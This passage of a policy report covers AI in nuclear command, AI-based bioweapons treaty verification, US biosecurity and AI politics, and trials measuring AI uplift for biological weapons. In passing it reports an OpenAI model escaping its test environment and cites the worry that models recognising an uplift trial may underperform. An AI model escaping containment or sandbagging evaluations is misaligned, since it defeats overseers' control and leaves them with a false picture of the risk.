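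Much of the declaration would be the same if AI did not exist. The signatories asked for lower alert levels, an end to launch-on-warning (firing before incoming missiles land), and negotiations to eliminate nuclear weapons within an agreed time. IPPNW's *Global Nobel Laureates Call for the Abolition of Nuclear Weapons* (2026), a press release from the physicians' group that helped initiate the meeting, put abolition first in its headline and the risks of AI second. The nuclear groups also adopted some of their new partners' demands. The declaration opposes fully automated self-improvement in AI systems that nobody can monitor or halt, and supports a coordinated slowdown of the most advanced AI development.

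An assembly in Chicago on preventing nuclear war, held a year earlier, offers a rough comparison, although its declaration also called for dialogue on AI. It drew about 20 laureates and 60 nuclear experts, according to the introduction to *The Nobel Laureate Assembly Declaration for the Prevention of Nuclear War* (2025). Taboada and Torres Fonseca (2026), in *Nobel Prize winners sign the Rome Declaration*, counted more than 30 laureates at the Rome event. Clarke (2026), in *Nobel Laureates Call for Slowing AI, Nuclear Arms Races*, reported more than 200 attendees in total, including experts from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. AI explains why those companies came, but it may not explain the rest of the growth, because the Vatican was the host and Pope Leo XIV had published an encyclical on AI two months before.

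The declaration binds nobody, including the AI companies whose employees attended. Nikita Gryazin of the European Leadership Network, whom Clarke quotes, called it "a useful starting point" and said its practical value would depend on whether governments turned its principles into rules.

### Nuclear proposals without an AI label

An American president can order a nuclear strike without anyone else's consent. In September 2016 Markey and Lieu, who later sponsored the AI launch bills, introduced the Restricting First Use of Nuclear Weapons Act, which would bar a president from using nuclear weapons first unless Congress had declared war and expressly authorised the strike. They have reintroduced it several times, including in 2023, the same year as the AI bill, and in 2025. Senator Elizabeth Warren, another sponsor of the AI bill, and Representative Adam Smith have proposed a law that would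 rule out first use altogether. Congress has not passed either bill.

The first-use bills had some of the same sponsors as the AI bill but would restrict the president much more. They would take away a power that every president since Truman has had, while a ban on AI launch would take away an option that no president has said he wants. Opponents argue that allies and enemies would doubt American threats if the first-use bills passed. The bills' failure doesn't show that an AI label would have helped them.

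Nuclear diplomacy that didn't involve AI had an even worse record. New START limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads each. Russia suspended its participation in 2023, and the treaty expired in February 2026 without a successor. Daryl Kimball, who directs the Arms Control Association, wrote in September that the Trump administration had promised a "new era" of arms control but had not since engaged constructively with Russia or China (Kimball (2026), in *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror*).

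Sorting the proposals by what they would cost a government explains their results better than sorting them by label.

| Proposal | AI label | What a government would give up | Result by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five-power statement that nuclear war "must never be fought", 2022 | No | Nothing immediate | All five recognised nuclear powers agreed |
| American, British and French pledge of human control, 2022 | No | Nothing, by their own account | Three governments agreed |
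| Biden and Xi statement, 2024 | Yes | No known plan | Two leaders agreed |
| Section 1638, 2024 | Yes | No specific programme | Became law |
| Ban on AI in nuclear targeting, 2026 | Yes | Possible planning tools | Left out of the Senate committee's draft |
| Limits on a president's first use | No | Sole authority to strike first | Never passed |
| Successor to New START | No | Freedom to deploy more warheads | No treaty |

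The proposals that required little of governments succeeded and those that required major concessions failed, whether or not they involved AI. Seven cases chosen for their relevance cannot establish a rule, but they give little reason to think that an AI label can win a major concession. The label may still have affected which minor commitments governments discussed.

### Whether the promise was worth having

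Critics of the human control pledges say governments promised only not to do things they never meant to do. Shanahan, a retired Air Force general who led the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, knew of no evidence in 2025 that any nuclear state intended to put AI directly into its NC3 systems or formal decision procedures. He considers automated launch authority well understood and relatively easy to ban. The harder problem, in his view, is AI in ordinary intelligence and conventional weapons systems, which could influence a nuclear decision without the leaders knowing.

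Experts disagree about how much AI is already used in nuclear command, control and communications (NC3). Participants at the Federation of American Scientists roundtable in February 2026 assumed that parts of NC3 already contained some. The disagreement may be partly about which systems count as NC3, because the US Air Force alone owns more than 100 NC3 systems and many others feed information into them. The pledges allow these uses of AI. McGuire, who pushed for the American pledge, says that a ban on AI throughout NC3 would be "profoundly wrong" because AI will improve warning and detection.

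Saltini and Pan, of the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, argue that such pledges can create a false sense of security. No one can easily verify them, and a person who trusts a faulty machine may approve a disastrous decision. Saltini and Pan propose borrowing a method from nuclear power regulation and setting a maximum probability of accidental launch, such as one in 10 million a year. Analysts would start from a possible error, such as an AI system reporting missiles that aren't there, and estimate the chance that every later safeguard would fail.

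A made-up example shows why a human in the chain may not be enough. Suppose an AI system produces one false warning a year, backup systems miss one such warning in 1,000, operators miss one in 100 and leaders act wrongly on one in 10. If those failures were independent, the yearly risk of an accidental launch would be one in a million, ten times the suggested limit, even though people control the last two steps. In a real crisis the failures would probably not be independent, since operators and leaders might trust the same machine. Saltini and Pan accept that analysts may be unable to estimate these probabilities with confidence, but think trying would still show how little a promise of human control guarantees.

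Russia, the country to which the pledges might matter most, was not part of the three-power pledge or the Lima statement, and it voted against both UN resolutions. It inherited Perimeter, or "Dead Hand", a system the Soviet Union built to make sure it could retaliate if an attack killed its leaders.

Defenders of the Lima statement value it mainly as a first step. China rarely agrees to say anything about its nuclear policy, and in July 2024 it suspended arms control talks with the United States over arms sales to Taiwan. But four months later, Xi accepted a sentence on nuclear weapons. Presenting it as an AI issue probably helped, because both governments could treat the sentence as part of a discussion about a new technology, without addressing the size of China's arsenal. Shanahan calls the statement "an important beginning" and hopes that officials will build on it.

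States have so far built little on the principle of human control over nuclear weapons. *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the Artificial Intelligence–Nuclear Nexus* (Su, Wan and colleagues, 2025) found that states broadly agreed on the principle but had not defined which actions it covered. Almost a year later, Kimball wrote that the nuclear powers had still not held sustained discussions on how to apply it. He urged Trump and Xi to begin talks on nuclear risk and AI at their planned September summit in Washington. A norm can still be useful if it makes a later violation more embarrassing, but that is hard to test while no government is known to want to break it.

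The American part of the promise has become more valuable since 2024. In June 2026 Trump ordered the Pentagon to rewrite its directive on autonomous weapons, and a ban written into law would survive such a revision. That durability is a better argument for the Senate's draft than any claim that the military is about to automate nuclear war.

### An AI system to verify the bioweapons treaty

The Biological Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1975, bans the development and possession of biological weapons but has no system for checking compliance. Governments spent more than six years negotiating one, but the talks collapsed in 2001 when the United States rejected the draft, arguing that inspections would fail to catch violators while exposing American biodefence work and companies' trade secrets. No later US administration tried to revive the draft.

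In September 2025 Trump told the UN General Assembly that his administration would lead an effort to enforce the Biological Weapons Convention by "pioneering an AI verification system that everyone can trust". The United States had ended talks on verifying the treaty under an earlier Republican administration, which rejected the draft agreement. Proposing an AI system let Trump promote verification without returning to that draft.

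AI could help with some of the work by comparing scientific publications, trade records, satellite images and the declarations that governments already submit, and directing analysts to apparent inconsistencies. But the earlier talks failed because governments disagreed, not because officials had too much data to read. The disputes were over who could enter a laboratory, what inspectors could see and how to tell a weapons programme from defensive research, which can use the same organisms and equipment. Inspectors cannot use a model to inspect a building that its owner keeps closed. If a model's output implicated a country, that country could blame the training data or the government that built the model.

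Trump did not explain in the speech what the system would examine, who would run it or how other countries would come to trust it. The convention's members had already set up a working group in 2022 to consider compliance and verification, among other subjects. It had hoped to finish by the end of 2025 but did not reach agreement in time. More than a year after the speech, the convention still has no verification system, with or without AI. The proposal gave diplomats their first reason in two decades to raise verification with Washington again, but no government has had to open a laboratory to inspectors because of it.

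### Biosecurity at the AI summits

International AI summits gave biosecurity groups another place to seek commitments. Progress on the Biological Weapons Convention depends on consensus, so a single government can block it. The summits also include AI companies, which control the models that biosecurity specialists worry about.

Governments took up biological misuse at the first AI summits. At Bletchley Park in Britain in November 2023, 28 countries and the European Union declared particular concern about AI risks in areas such as cyber security and biotechnology. In Seoul the following May, ministers went further and named the danger that an AI system could help non-state groups acquire chemical or biological weapons. Sixteen AI companies also promised in Seoul that, before the next summit, they would publish the levels of risk they considered intolerable. Several of the resulting documents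 cover biological weapons. OpenAI and Anthropic had already published policies of this kind in 2023, so the summits do not fully account for them.

The leaders' statements then moved away from biological risks. In Paris in February 2025, about 60 signatories endorsed a statement on inclusive and sustainable AI, which the United States and Britain declined to sign. It contained no specific commitment on biological weapons. The clearest discussion of biological risks connected with the summit was in the *International AI Safety Report*, a scientific review that governments had commissioned after Bletchley, published shortly before the Paris meeting. The report informed the delegates but did not commit them to anything.

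Biosecurity groups tried to put biological misuse back on the agenda for the New Delhi AI summit in February 2026. NTI published an appeal, "Why Responsible AIxBio Innovation Must Be on New Delhi's Agenda". It noted that Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic had warned that people could misuse their models to cause biological harm, and it called the summit a critical moment for policymakers, developers and biosecurity experts to agree on responsible governance. More than 80 countries and organisations, this time including the United States, endorsed the summit's declaration. The declaration was voluntary and focused on access to AI and its economic and social benefits. Like the Paris statement, it set no specific rule on biological misuse.

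The summit texts seem to have followed the hosts' priorities more than the efforts of biosecurity groups. Britain called its meeting a "safety" summit and wanted to discuss catastrophic misuse. France and India called theirs "action" and "impact" summits, and invited governments to discuss investment, development and access. NTI was better organised for New Delhi than for Bletchley because it had set up its AIxBio forum in between, but it gained less from the leaders' declaration. Switzerland plans to host the next summit in 2027 in Geneva, where members of the Biological Weapons Convention are also due to hold their next review conference by the end of that year.

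## What happens when the politics of AI change

Groups that present biosecurity or nuclear work as AI work benefit from the attention AI receives, but they may suffer if that attention fades or turns into a political fight. Biosecurity groups have recently seen public interest drop. COVID-19 killed more than a million Americans, yet within three years most Americans no longer considered it a top priority for the government.

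### The issue-attention cycle

The American economist Anthony Downs described the usual pattern in "Up and Down with Ecology", a 1972 essay about environmental politics. His issue-attention cycle has five stages. In the first, specialists worry about a serious problem that the public has not noticed. In the second, a dramatic event causes alarm and confidence that the country can solve the problem if it tries. In the third, people learn what a solution would cost and that some of them would have to give up benefits. In the fourth, many become discouraged or bored, and attention often shifts to another issue. In the fifth, the problem gets only occasional attention, whether or not anyone has solved it.

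Downs thought this was most likely when a problem harmed only a minority, came from arrangements that benefited many people or a powerful few, and did not stay exciting for long. Pandemic preparedness fits this description well between outbreaks, because the people it will protect don't yet know they will need it. AI fits less well because it could affect most workers, and new models keep giving people more reasons to worry.

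Downs also noticed that the agencies and programmes governments create during the alarm usually survive it. In a given policy area, the US government has normally created and reorganised most of them when public concern was at its peak or just afterwards. Advocates therefore have a short time to win lasting ones.

### Pandemic preparedness after COVID-19

In September 2021 President Biden's advisers proposed spending $65.3 billion over seven to ten years on faster vaccines, better tests and other defences against the next pandemic. Biden's budget request of March 2022 sought $88.2 billion over five years, or about $17.6 billion a year. Congress did not provide it. The spending law of December 2022 raised the combined budgets for developing drugs and vaccines against biological threats and for the national medical stockpile by about $325 million. Other preparedness programmes also received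 money, but the total was far below what Biden had requested. Congress also did not provide the $20 billion he requested the following year.

Public interest fell over the same period. In the Pew Research Center's January surveys, the share of adults who wanted the president and Congress to make the coronavirus a top priority dropped from 78% in 2021 to 60% in 2022 and 26% in 2023. Biden made his largest request after the decline had begun. Fading interest was probably not the only reason the request failed, because Republicans also complained that agencies had not accounted for earlier relief money.

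The December 2022 law created a permanent White House office for pandemic preparedness, but the Trump administration left it almost empty in 2025. Many provisions of the main federal pandemic preparedness law had already expired in September 2023. A Senate committee worked on a renewal bill, but it never reached a floor vote (Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues, *Deterrence by Resilience*, Harvard's Belfer Center, 2026). Congressional leaders put a renewal into a large spending bill in December 2024, but dropped it within days, after Elon Musk and Donald Trump attacked the whole package. A 2025 health bill included parts of the renewal, but no committee had taken that bill up by August 2026.

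The field has lost staff as well. Mehta and Hopkins report that cuts to HHS's workforce and budget have stalled important biosecurity work. Sherwood-Randall and colleagues write that the United States has lacked the means to detect foreign outbreaks as early as it once did since it left the World Health Organization.

The anthrax letters of 2001 had a more lasting effect. In 2002 Congress tightened control over who may hold dangerous pathogens, under what is now the Federal Select Agent Program. In November 2026 the Congressional Research Service found no overarching federal biosecurity law with enforceable penalties beyond that programme's. HHS's voluntary guidance on DNA screening lasted 13 years.

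### American AI politics since 2023

In May 2023, hundreds of researchers and executives signed a statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. By the end of the year, Biden had signed an executive order on AI, and Britain and the United States had both announced AI safety institutes.

Washington's emphasis shifted to competition in early 2025. In January, Trump withdrew Biden's AI order and signed his own on American leadership in AI. Vice President JD Vance told other governments in Paris the next month that he had come to talk about AI opportunity rather than AI safety. Britain renamed its institute the AI Security Institute a few days later. In June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick turned the American institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), as FedScoop recounts. Britain changed its institute's name first, although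 Mehta and Hopkins describe it as following the American lead.

Biosecurity fared better in this shift than some other AI subjects. Both governments kept biological weapons among the risks their institutes would study, since misuse by terrorists or hostile states was a security problem whatever the institutes were called. A group that had described its work as AI safety could call it national security without changing much else.

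Public opinion barely moved while politicians changed course. Pew found that 52% of Americans were more concerned than excited about AI in 2023 and 50% were in 2025. Politicians can therefore lose interest in a problem while the public is still worried about it, a case Downs's account does not really cover.

Politicians in Washington became alarmed about AI again in 2026. Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, wrote that the cyber capabilities of Anthropic's Mythos model had motivated her to back a broad AI bill, according to LawAI, a legal research organisation. Trump signed an order on AI safety and cyber security shortly before she and a Republican colleague released a draft of the bill in June. After an OpenAI model escaped its test environment in July, House members proposed letting the government shut down or restrict risky models, as Baeza Garcia (2026) reported in *House AI 'Kill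 Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack*.

By October 64% of American adults thought AI was developing too fast, 27% thought the pace was about right and 8% thought it was too slow, according to an AP-NORC poll described in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast, a new AP-NORC poll finds* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026). Two-thirds disapproved of Trump's handling of AI, but few thought either party had an advantage on the issue. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that eight in ten want the government to prioritise human control of AI, with similar support for protecting American workers. Promoting innovation and competing with China were the main aims of federal policy in 2025, but only about half of adults considered promoting innovation highly important, and slightly fewer said so of competing with China.

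Sponsors of a ban on AI launching nuclear weapons could reasonably cite the result on human control. Biosecurity groups have less to cite, because the priorities Ortutay and Sanders report do not include biological weapons. Interest in AI could stay high for years but focus on jobs, electricity and data centres, in which case DNA orders would get no more attention than before.

### When an issue attracts too much attention

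The draft that Trahan released in June with Jay Obernolte, a Republican, shows how much opposition a prominent bill can attract. Their Great American AI Act would for three years override state laws on developing AI models, and Obernolte had tried for months to find a Democrat who would accept such a measure. The House Democratic Commission on AI opposed the 269-page text within hours, according to DLA Piper's *US Federal*. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) quoted a safety group's complaint that the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. By contrast, Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026) described the White House as sceptical of any strict requirements on companies.

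A DNA screening rule in that bill would have faced all of these opponents, but the draft did not contain one. The *Section-by-Section Summary Great American Artificial Intelligence Act (Discussion Draft)* from Rep. Obernolte's office lists audits, safety reports, whistleblower protections and dozens of workforce measures, but nothing on DNA synthesis. In July the sponsors introduced the audits and transparency reports as a separate bill, according to the Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*.

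The same month, the House passed H.R. 3029, a narrow biosecurity bill that directs NIST to research how to measure DNA screening and to lead the development of standards. The bill does not require suppliers to follow them. In the July 20 floor debate (Congressional Record, 2026), a supporter argued that standards would help businesses grow and keep good jobs in the United States. Brian Babin, who chairs the House Science Committee, praised the bill for strengthening both biosecurity and competitiveness in the committee's *Chairman Babin Applauds House Passage of Bipartisan Biosecurity and Geothermal Legislation*. The bill passed the same day as a geothermal energy bill, which suggests it caused little controversy.

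### Stand-alone bills and broad AI bills

Sherwood-Randall and colleagues list biosecurity and AI bills from the two most recent Congresses and record which ones reached a markup, the session at which a committee amends a bill and votes on it. The table below counts their entries and adds the House vote on H.R. 3029, which their list omits.

| Type of bill | Entries | Committee markup | Floor vote |
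|---|---|---|---|
| Biosecurity, without AI in the title | 26 | 7 | 3 |
| Biosecurity, with AI in the title | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| AI governance | 33 | 5 | 2 |

Seven of the 29 biosecurity bills (24%) reached a markup, a slightly higher rate than the 15% for AI bills. None of the three biosecurity bills with AI in the title reached one, but this could easily be chance, because three bills picked at random from the 29 would all lack a markup about 42% of the time. Two bills that Representative Anna Eshoo introduced in the same month of 2023 allow a closer comparison. One was on DNA screening and the other was on AI and biosecurity, and neither reached a markup.

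The bills that reached the floor were mostly narrow. Both AI bills concerned sexual images made or shared without consent. Apart from H.R. 3029, the biosecurity bills sought to ban federal contracts with certain Chinese biotechnology companies or to require Senate approval of any WHO pandemic agreement. Suspicion of China and the WHO seems to have motivated Congress more than the need to prepare for an outbreak did.

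Few of the broad AI bills dealt with biology. Senator Mitt Romney's 2024 proposal for a federal office to review advanced models would have covered biological weapons, as would a 2025 bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal to evaluate models before release. Neither reached a markup. Two failures are too few to show that the AI provisions were the problem, especially since most stand-alone bills failed too.

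The list is also limited as evidence. It includes only bills chosen as representative, some entries repeat an earlier proposal, and one AI entry was a draft that nobody had formally introduced. More importantly, the table doesn't show when a bill becomes law as part of another bill. The latest version of the BIOSECURE Act, the ban on Chinese biotechnology contracts, has no markup or floor vote in the table, yet it became law in December 2025 as part of the annual defence act.

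It therefore matters a great deal which larger bill carries a proposal. Congress passes a defence act every year but has never passed a broad law regulating AI. Axios' *Sen. Todd Young readies AI biotech bill package* (August 2025) reported that Young's bills might "hitch a ride" on must-pass legislation. A year later, none of the five biotechnology proposals that Sherwood-Randall and colleagues list under Young's name had reached a markup, though they could still become part of a larger law.

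There is no clear evidence that disputes over AI regulation or an AI company have delayed a biosecurity bill. H.R. 10197, the House bill to require DNA screening, dates only from August 31, 2026. PolicySoup's *H.R. 10197 (119th)* (2026) shows that the bill went to the Energy and Commerce Committee, which also handles much of the AI legislation, so the two subjects may compete for the committee's time. A dispute over military AI helped one nuclear proposal, the Senate's draft ban on letting AI launch nuclear weapons. Screening bills could lose support if the AI executives who endorsed them became a political liability.

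### How a field can protect its gains

Permanent laws have the best record, but they need people to carry them out. The Select Agent Program has outlasted the anthrax scare by more than two decades. The White House pandemic office also still exists in law, but almost nobody has been working in it. The 2026 DNA screening policy has neither kind of protection. It calls for a review at least every four years, as NTI notes, which could give every president a chance to weaken it. A law is not always necessary, since CAISI has kept testing models under a new name and a new president without formal authorisation from Congress. The Great American AI Act would provide that authorisation, along with up to $100 million a year through 2029.

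A second justification, laboratory safety, helped DNA screening survive the withdrawal of Executive Order 14110. Supporters of the Senate screening bill still use several arguments. The Federation of American Scientists welcomed the bill for addressing a lack of clear, accountable oversight of biological risks, and pointed to a provision giving the White House 90 days to assess the whole system. But screening is only one case, and a second argument can attract new opponents. Pandemic preparedness, for example, would be a natural argument for screening if COVID-19 had not made it so divisive.

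Separate budgets have protected programmes for long periods, but not completely. In 2004 Congress set aside $5.6 billion over ten years for Project BioShield to buy drugs and vaccines against biological and other attacks, which gave manufacturers a reason to develop products that had no ordinary market. Congress later diverted well over a billion dollars of this to other health programmes, and since the original fund ran out BioShield has had to compete for money every year. The Nunn-Lugar programme, which Congress created in 1991 to secure Soviet weapons, has done better. It has its own place in the defence budget and still receives hundreds of millions of dollars a year, much of it now to counter biological threats outside Russia.

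Allies outside AI are the hardest defence to test, because bills that attract them may be easier to pass anyway. The NIST standards bill is one encouraging case. Yadira Caraveo, a Democrat, introduced the first version in August 2024 with Rich McCormick, a Republican, and lost her seat that November. McCormick stayed with the bill, Andrea Salinas replaced Caraveo as his partner on it, and their version passed the House less than two years after the first was introduced. Screening also has commercial allies in the DNA suppliers. Nuclear groups have no equivalent, because no industry would profit from limits on who or what can launch a missile.

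## Whether AI-enabled biological threats have been exaggerated, and the backlash if they have

A group that warns about AI-assisted bioweapons can lose support if legislators and donors come to think it exaggerated, even while AI stays prominent. Whether the warnings were exaggerated depends on when people made them and what they claimed. Tests of 2023 chatbots gave little support to that year's alarm. The evidence on models released in 2026 is more worrying but incomplete, and much of it comes from the companies that sell them.

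### Tests of the first chatbots

In 2023 Emily Soice, Kevin Esvelt and colleagues at MIT asked three small groups of students without scientific training to find out from chatbots how someone might cause a pandemic. They concluded, in an influential early warning, that language models would make pandemic agents widely accessible. Peppin, Reuel and colleagues objected in *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024) that nobody had given similar students the same task with only the internet. Without that comparison, the exercise could not measure how much the chatbots helped beyond the internet alone.

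RAND's *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (Mouton, Lucas and Guest, 2024) added the missing comparison, between four teams that had only the internet and eight that also had one of two language models. Each team of three people played attackers in invented scenarios, of which there were four. The teams had seven weeks, and up to 80 hours per member, to write a plan. Specialists in biology and security then scored how workable each plan was, out of nine.

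Plans written with a model averaged 3.30, and those written without one averaged 3.52. If the models made no difference, a gap at least that large would occur by chance about 64% of the time. No plan was good enough to carry out. However, 12 teams are too few to detect a modest benefit, and a team's makeup seemed to matter more than whether it had a model. One of the models refused many questions. The exercise covered only planning and used models from the summer of 2023. DailyAI quoted Mouton's warning that later models might succeed where these had failed.

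OpenAI ran a larger test of GPT-4 at about the same time, involving 50 biologists with doctorates and 50 undergraduates. It found no statistically significant uplift, but Walsh (2024), in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, noted that the result would have been significant without a correction for measuring many outcomes at once. Researchers make this correction because a few outcomes will look positive by luck. The correction was reasonable, but it made a real effect easier to miss.

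In December 2024 Peppin and colleagues reviewed this work and concluded that the evidence did not support popular fears about AI and biological weapons. That was fair at the time, because none of the three studies that compared a model with the internet had shown a clear benefit from the model, although all three had used the same contractor, Gryphon Scientific. Several of the reviewers worked for Cohere or Mistral, which sell language models, but others came from universities and research institutes. Peppin and colleagues limited their conclusion to the models then available and called for research on the whole path to an attack, including materials, skills and laboratories, since information is only an early step.

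### The safeguards of 2025

Anthropic tested Claude Opus 4 before releasing it in May 2025. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025), groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group had only the internet, and the others also had Claude with its safeguards removed. The consultancy Deloitte graded the plans. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026), which compares trials of this kind, gives the uplift as 2.53 times for Opus 4 and 1.70 times for the smaller Sonnet 4. It also lists an eight-person laboratory trial that Anthropic reported in 2025, which found no evidence of uplift.

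According to a summary of Anthropic's *System card* (2025), the company could not rule out from these results that Opus 4 had reached the level at which its policy required stronger protections, so it released the model with those protections switched on. In July 2025 OpenAI took a similar step with ChatGPT agent, a version of its chatbot that can carry out tasks on a computer. The company acknowledged that it had no definitive evidence that the agent could help a novice cause severe biological harm.

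Both companies adopted these safeguards while uncertain whether a chatbot could help someone build a weapon. Advocates who cite the safeguards as proof that it can are claiming more than either company did. Precautions are most useful before a danger is proved, so sceptics are also wrong to dismiss the safeguards for lack of proof.

At the end of the year RAND published a much more alarming paper than its 2024 study. In *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, Brent and McKelvey (2025) argued that safety assessments relied too heavily on tacit knowledge, the practical skill that people normally acquire by doing a job rather than reading about it. One of their examples was a Norwegian ultranationalist who taught himself the difficult chemistry needed to make a bomb. His case shows that a determined amateur can learn dangerous laboratory skills, but making explosives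 is a different task from growing a virus. The paper also had different authors and presented an argument rather than repeating RAND's experiment with newer models.

### Novices in a real laboratory

In the summer of 2025 the research group Active Site ran the largest public trial so far of whether language models help beginners with physical laboratory work. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the trial. The 153 participants had little laboratory experience, and most were undergraduates. The researchers randomly assigned 77 participants to use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the usual biological safety filters. The other 76 had the internet with AI tools blocked.

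Participants worked without instruction for eight weeks, in 39 four-hour sessions. Their five tasks simulated making a virus from a known genetic sequence, and the virus they worked with was harmless. Assessors judged the results without knowing who had used a model.

Four people with models (5.2%) and five without (6.6%) completed the three central tasks. The group with models had a higher success rate on four of the five individual tasks, and more of its members reached almost every intermediate step. Hong and colleagues later pooled the results and estimated that a model made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 times, which would mean models made success less likely, to 2.62 times. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single chatbot.

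The trial is better evidence against a very large benefit than against a moderate one. Hong and colleagues had expected about 19% of the internet group and 40% of the model group to finish. Because only nine people did, the trial had roughly a 36% chance of detecting a true doubling of the odds of success. The trial was also easier than a real attack, because participants did not have to obtain materials, set up a laboratory or combine the separate tasks into one project. But a determined attacker might be better at questioning a model than students with four hours of training.

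In the same month, *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, 2026) reported a far larger effect on computer-based tasks. Novices with language models were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet, on problems that could take up to 13 hours. These novices also beat experts on three of the four sets of questions with expert scores. Models working alone often did better than the novices using them, so the novices were not getting the most out of the models.

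One explanation for the gap is that a chatbot cannot teach people to work with their hands. Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, a biodefence scholar, has long criticised threat assessments for neglecting hands-on skill. In November 2026, however, researchers from SecureBio and RAND published evidence that bad advice from the models was also to blame. Their paper, *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026), reviewed the participants' notebooks and conversations with the models, concentrating on one task in which people had to choose the right components and method before starting the practical work.

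Of the 60 people with models who got as far as requesting materials for this task, 12 succeeded. In the original coding, 56 had chosen correctly, so most seemed to have failed in the lab. Rodriguez and colleagues found that only 29 had used the right components and method, so the success rate in the practical stage might have been as high as 41%, rather than 21%. They also found that 2026 models no longer made several of the mistakes that had misled participants.

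The 2025 result may already understate what current models can do, since their advice was better in 2026. But a new trial might not find more uplift, because people who avoided one error might have made another. *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier* (Jia, Bostock and Mak, 2026), another SecureBio essay, argues that the simplest route to misuse needs only basic laboratory skills. If so, inexperience offers less protection than many biosecurity specialists assume.

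### Tests of the models of 2026

Anthropic's own assessments of the risk became more serious in 2026. In June it treated Mythos 5 as having reached its threshold for help with known chemical or biological weapons, but not its separate threshold for help with new ones. It said the judgment about new weapons was much less clear than for earlier models, and thought that without safeguards Mythos 5 could significantly help attackers who already had substantial resources. That same month it judged that the less capable Sonnet 5 gave only limited help to people who otherwise could not develop such weapons, though it was uncertain how much.

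Outsiders have found it hard to check these judgments. *Review of the CB Risk Determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* urged Anthropic to develop new tests with third parties, run more trials with people and commission independent risk assessments. Models may also have learned to recognise a test. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) raises the possibility that a model that detects an uplift trial will underperform, which could make a reassuring score misleading.

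AI agents may also make specialised design software easier to use. In *Can LLM Agents Select and Engage with Biological Tools?* (June 2026), Lee, Worland and colleagues tested seven agents for RAND and found that they could choose such tools and begin to operate them. The researchers did not claim that the agents could design a weapon, and recommended testing that ability directly.

Unlike the earlier trials, the newest one was meant to find out how much risk Reflection's Beam model would add if people could already use another capable model. In November Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) compared the help that novices got from Beam with the help they got from Kimi K3, a rival Chinese model. This is a sensible thing for a company to test when deciding on a release, but the added risk could be very small even if both models were dangerous. Reflection acknowledged that the trial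 was small, had no statistically significant result, covered one pathogen and involved no laboratory work. It has begun laboratory trials for more capable models.

Evidence of real misuse is just as easy to overstate. In September Anthropic reported that it had disrupted five cases in which people used Claude for work that might support biological weapons. Two involved gain-of-function research on dangerous viruses, which can have legitimate purposes. *How AI makes biological research more dangerous* (Bettelheim and Owens, 2026) quotes Anthropic's conclusion that the cases were not evidence of "the imminence of biological threats" made worse by Claude. The next day Elgan (2026) covered the report under the title *Rogue actors are already creating bioweapons using AI*, a claim Anthropic had taken care not to make.

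### Three kinds of evidence

*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* reports that the best models score about 52% on a set of practical virology questions, compared with about 22% for human experts. These scores are good evidence that models can provide knowledge that a novice lacks, but a novice using one may still ask the wrong question or fail to notice a wrong answer.

A human trial measures whether people do better at a particular task with a model. If it finds no significant difference, the model may not help, or the trial may have been too small to detect its effect. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review, warns against directly comparing uplift figures from written tests, computer exercises and laboratory trials. Zhang's 4.16 and Hong and colleagues' 1.4 therefore do not estimate the same quantity. The review also recommends reporting results separately for lone attackers,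 organised groups and insiders. A well-equipped group may need only a little advice, while an isolated beginner may fail even with a lot.

A company's safeguards show how much risk it is willing to accept. They depend on its test results, but also on its policies, its legal worries and its wish to avoid blocking legitimate scientists. *Do AI biorisk thresholds need intermediate warning levels* points out that Anthropic introduced safeguards to stop its model from helping people develop new weapons, even though it had judged that the model fell below the threshold for that capability.

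The date of the model matters as much as the kind of test. Hong and colleagues published in February 2026, but most of the models they tested came out before July 2025. A legislator who cites the RAND exercise today is relying on a test of software more than three years old. But stronger models in 2026 do not make the 2023 MIT exercise a good experiment. In July 2023 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told the Senate there was a substantial risk that within two to three years AI could supply the missing steps in making a biological weapon. His company's recent assessments fit that forecast, but no public laboratory trial has yet confirmed it.

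### The attack on the evidence for restricting open models

By late 2023, warnings about AI and bioterrorism had reached the top of the American government. Semafor's *Why AI-assisted bioterrorism became a top concern for OpenAI and Anthropic* quoted Vice President Kamala Harris on "AI-formulated bioweapons" and described similar warnings from AI companies and RAND. People also cited the danger as a reason not to release open models, which anyone can download and modify, so supporters of these models were among the first to examine the evidence closely.

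The 2023 essay *Propaganda or Science*, by the pseudonymous blogger 1a3orn, checked every biological citation in a paper on open models from the Centre for the Governance of AI. It argued that a model adds danger only if people cannot easily get the same information elsewhere and lack of information is what stops them from making a weapon. According to 1a3orn, none of the citations showed that both conditions held. 1a3orn judged the best evidence to be statements by Anthropic based on data that outsiders could not see, and traced much of the rest to the MIT exercise, which had no comparison group. 1a3orn also noted that Open Philanthropy had funded almost all the papers the essay criticised, and accused the funder of paying for research that would reach the same conclusion whatever the facts.

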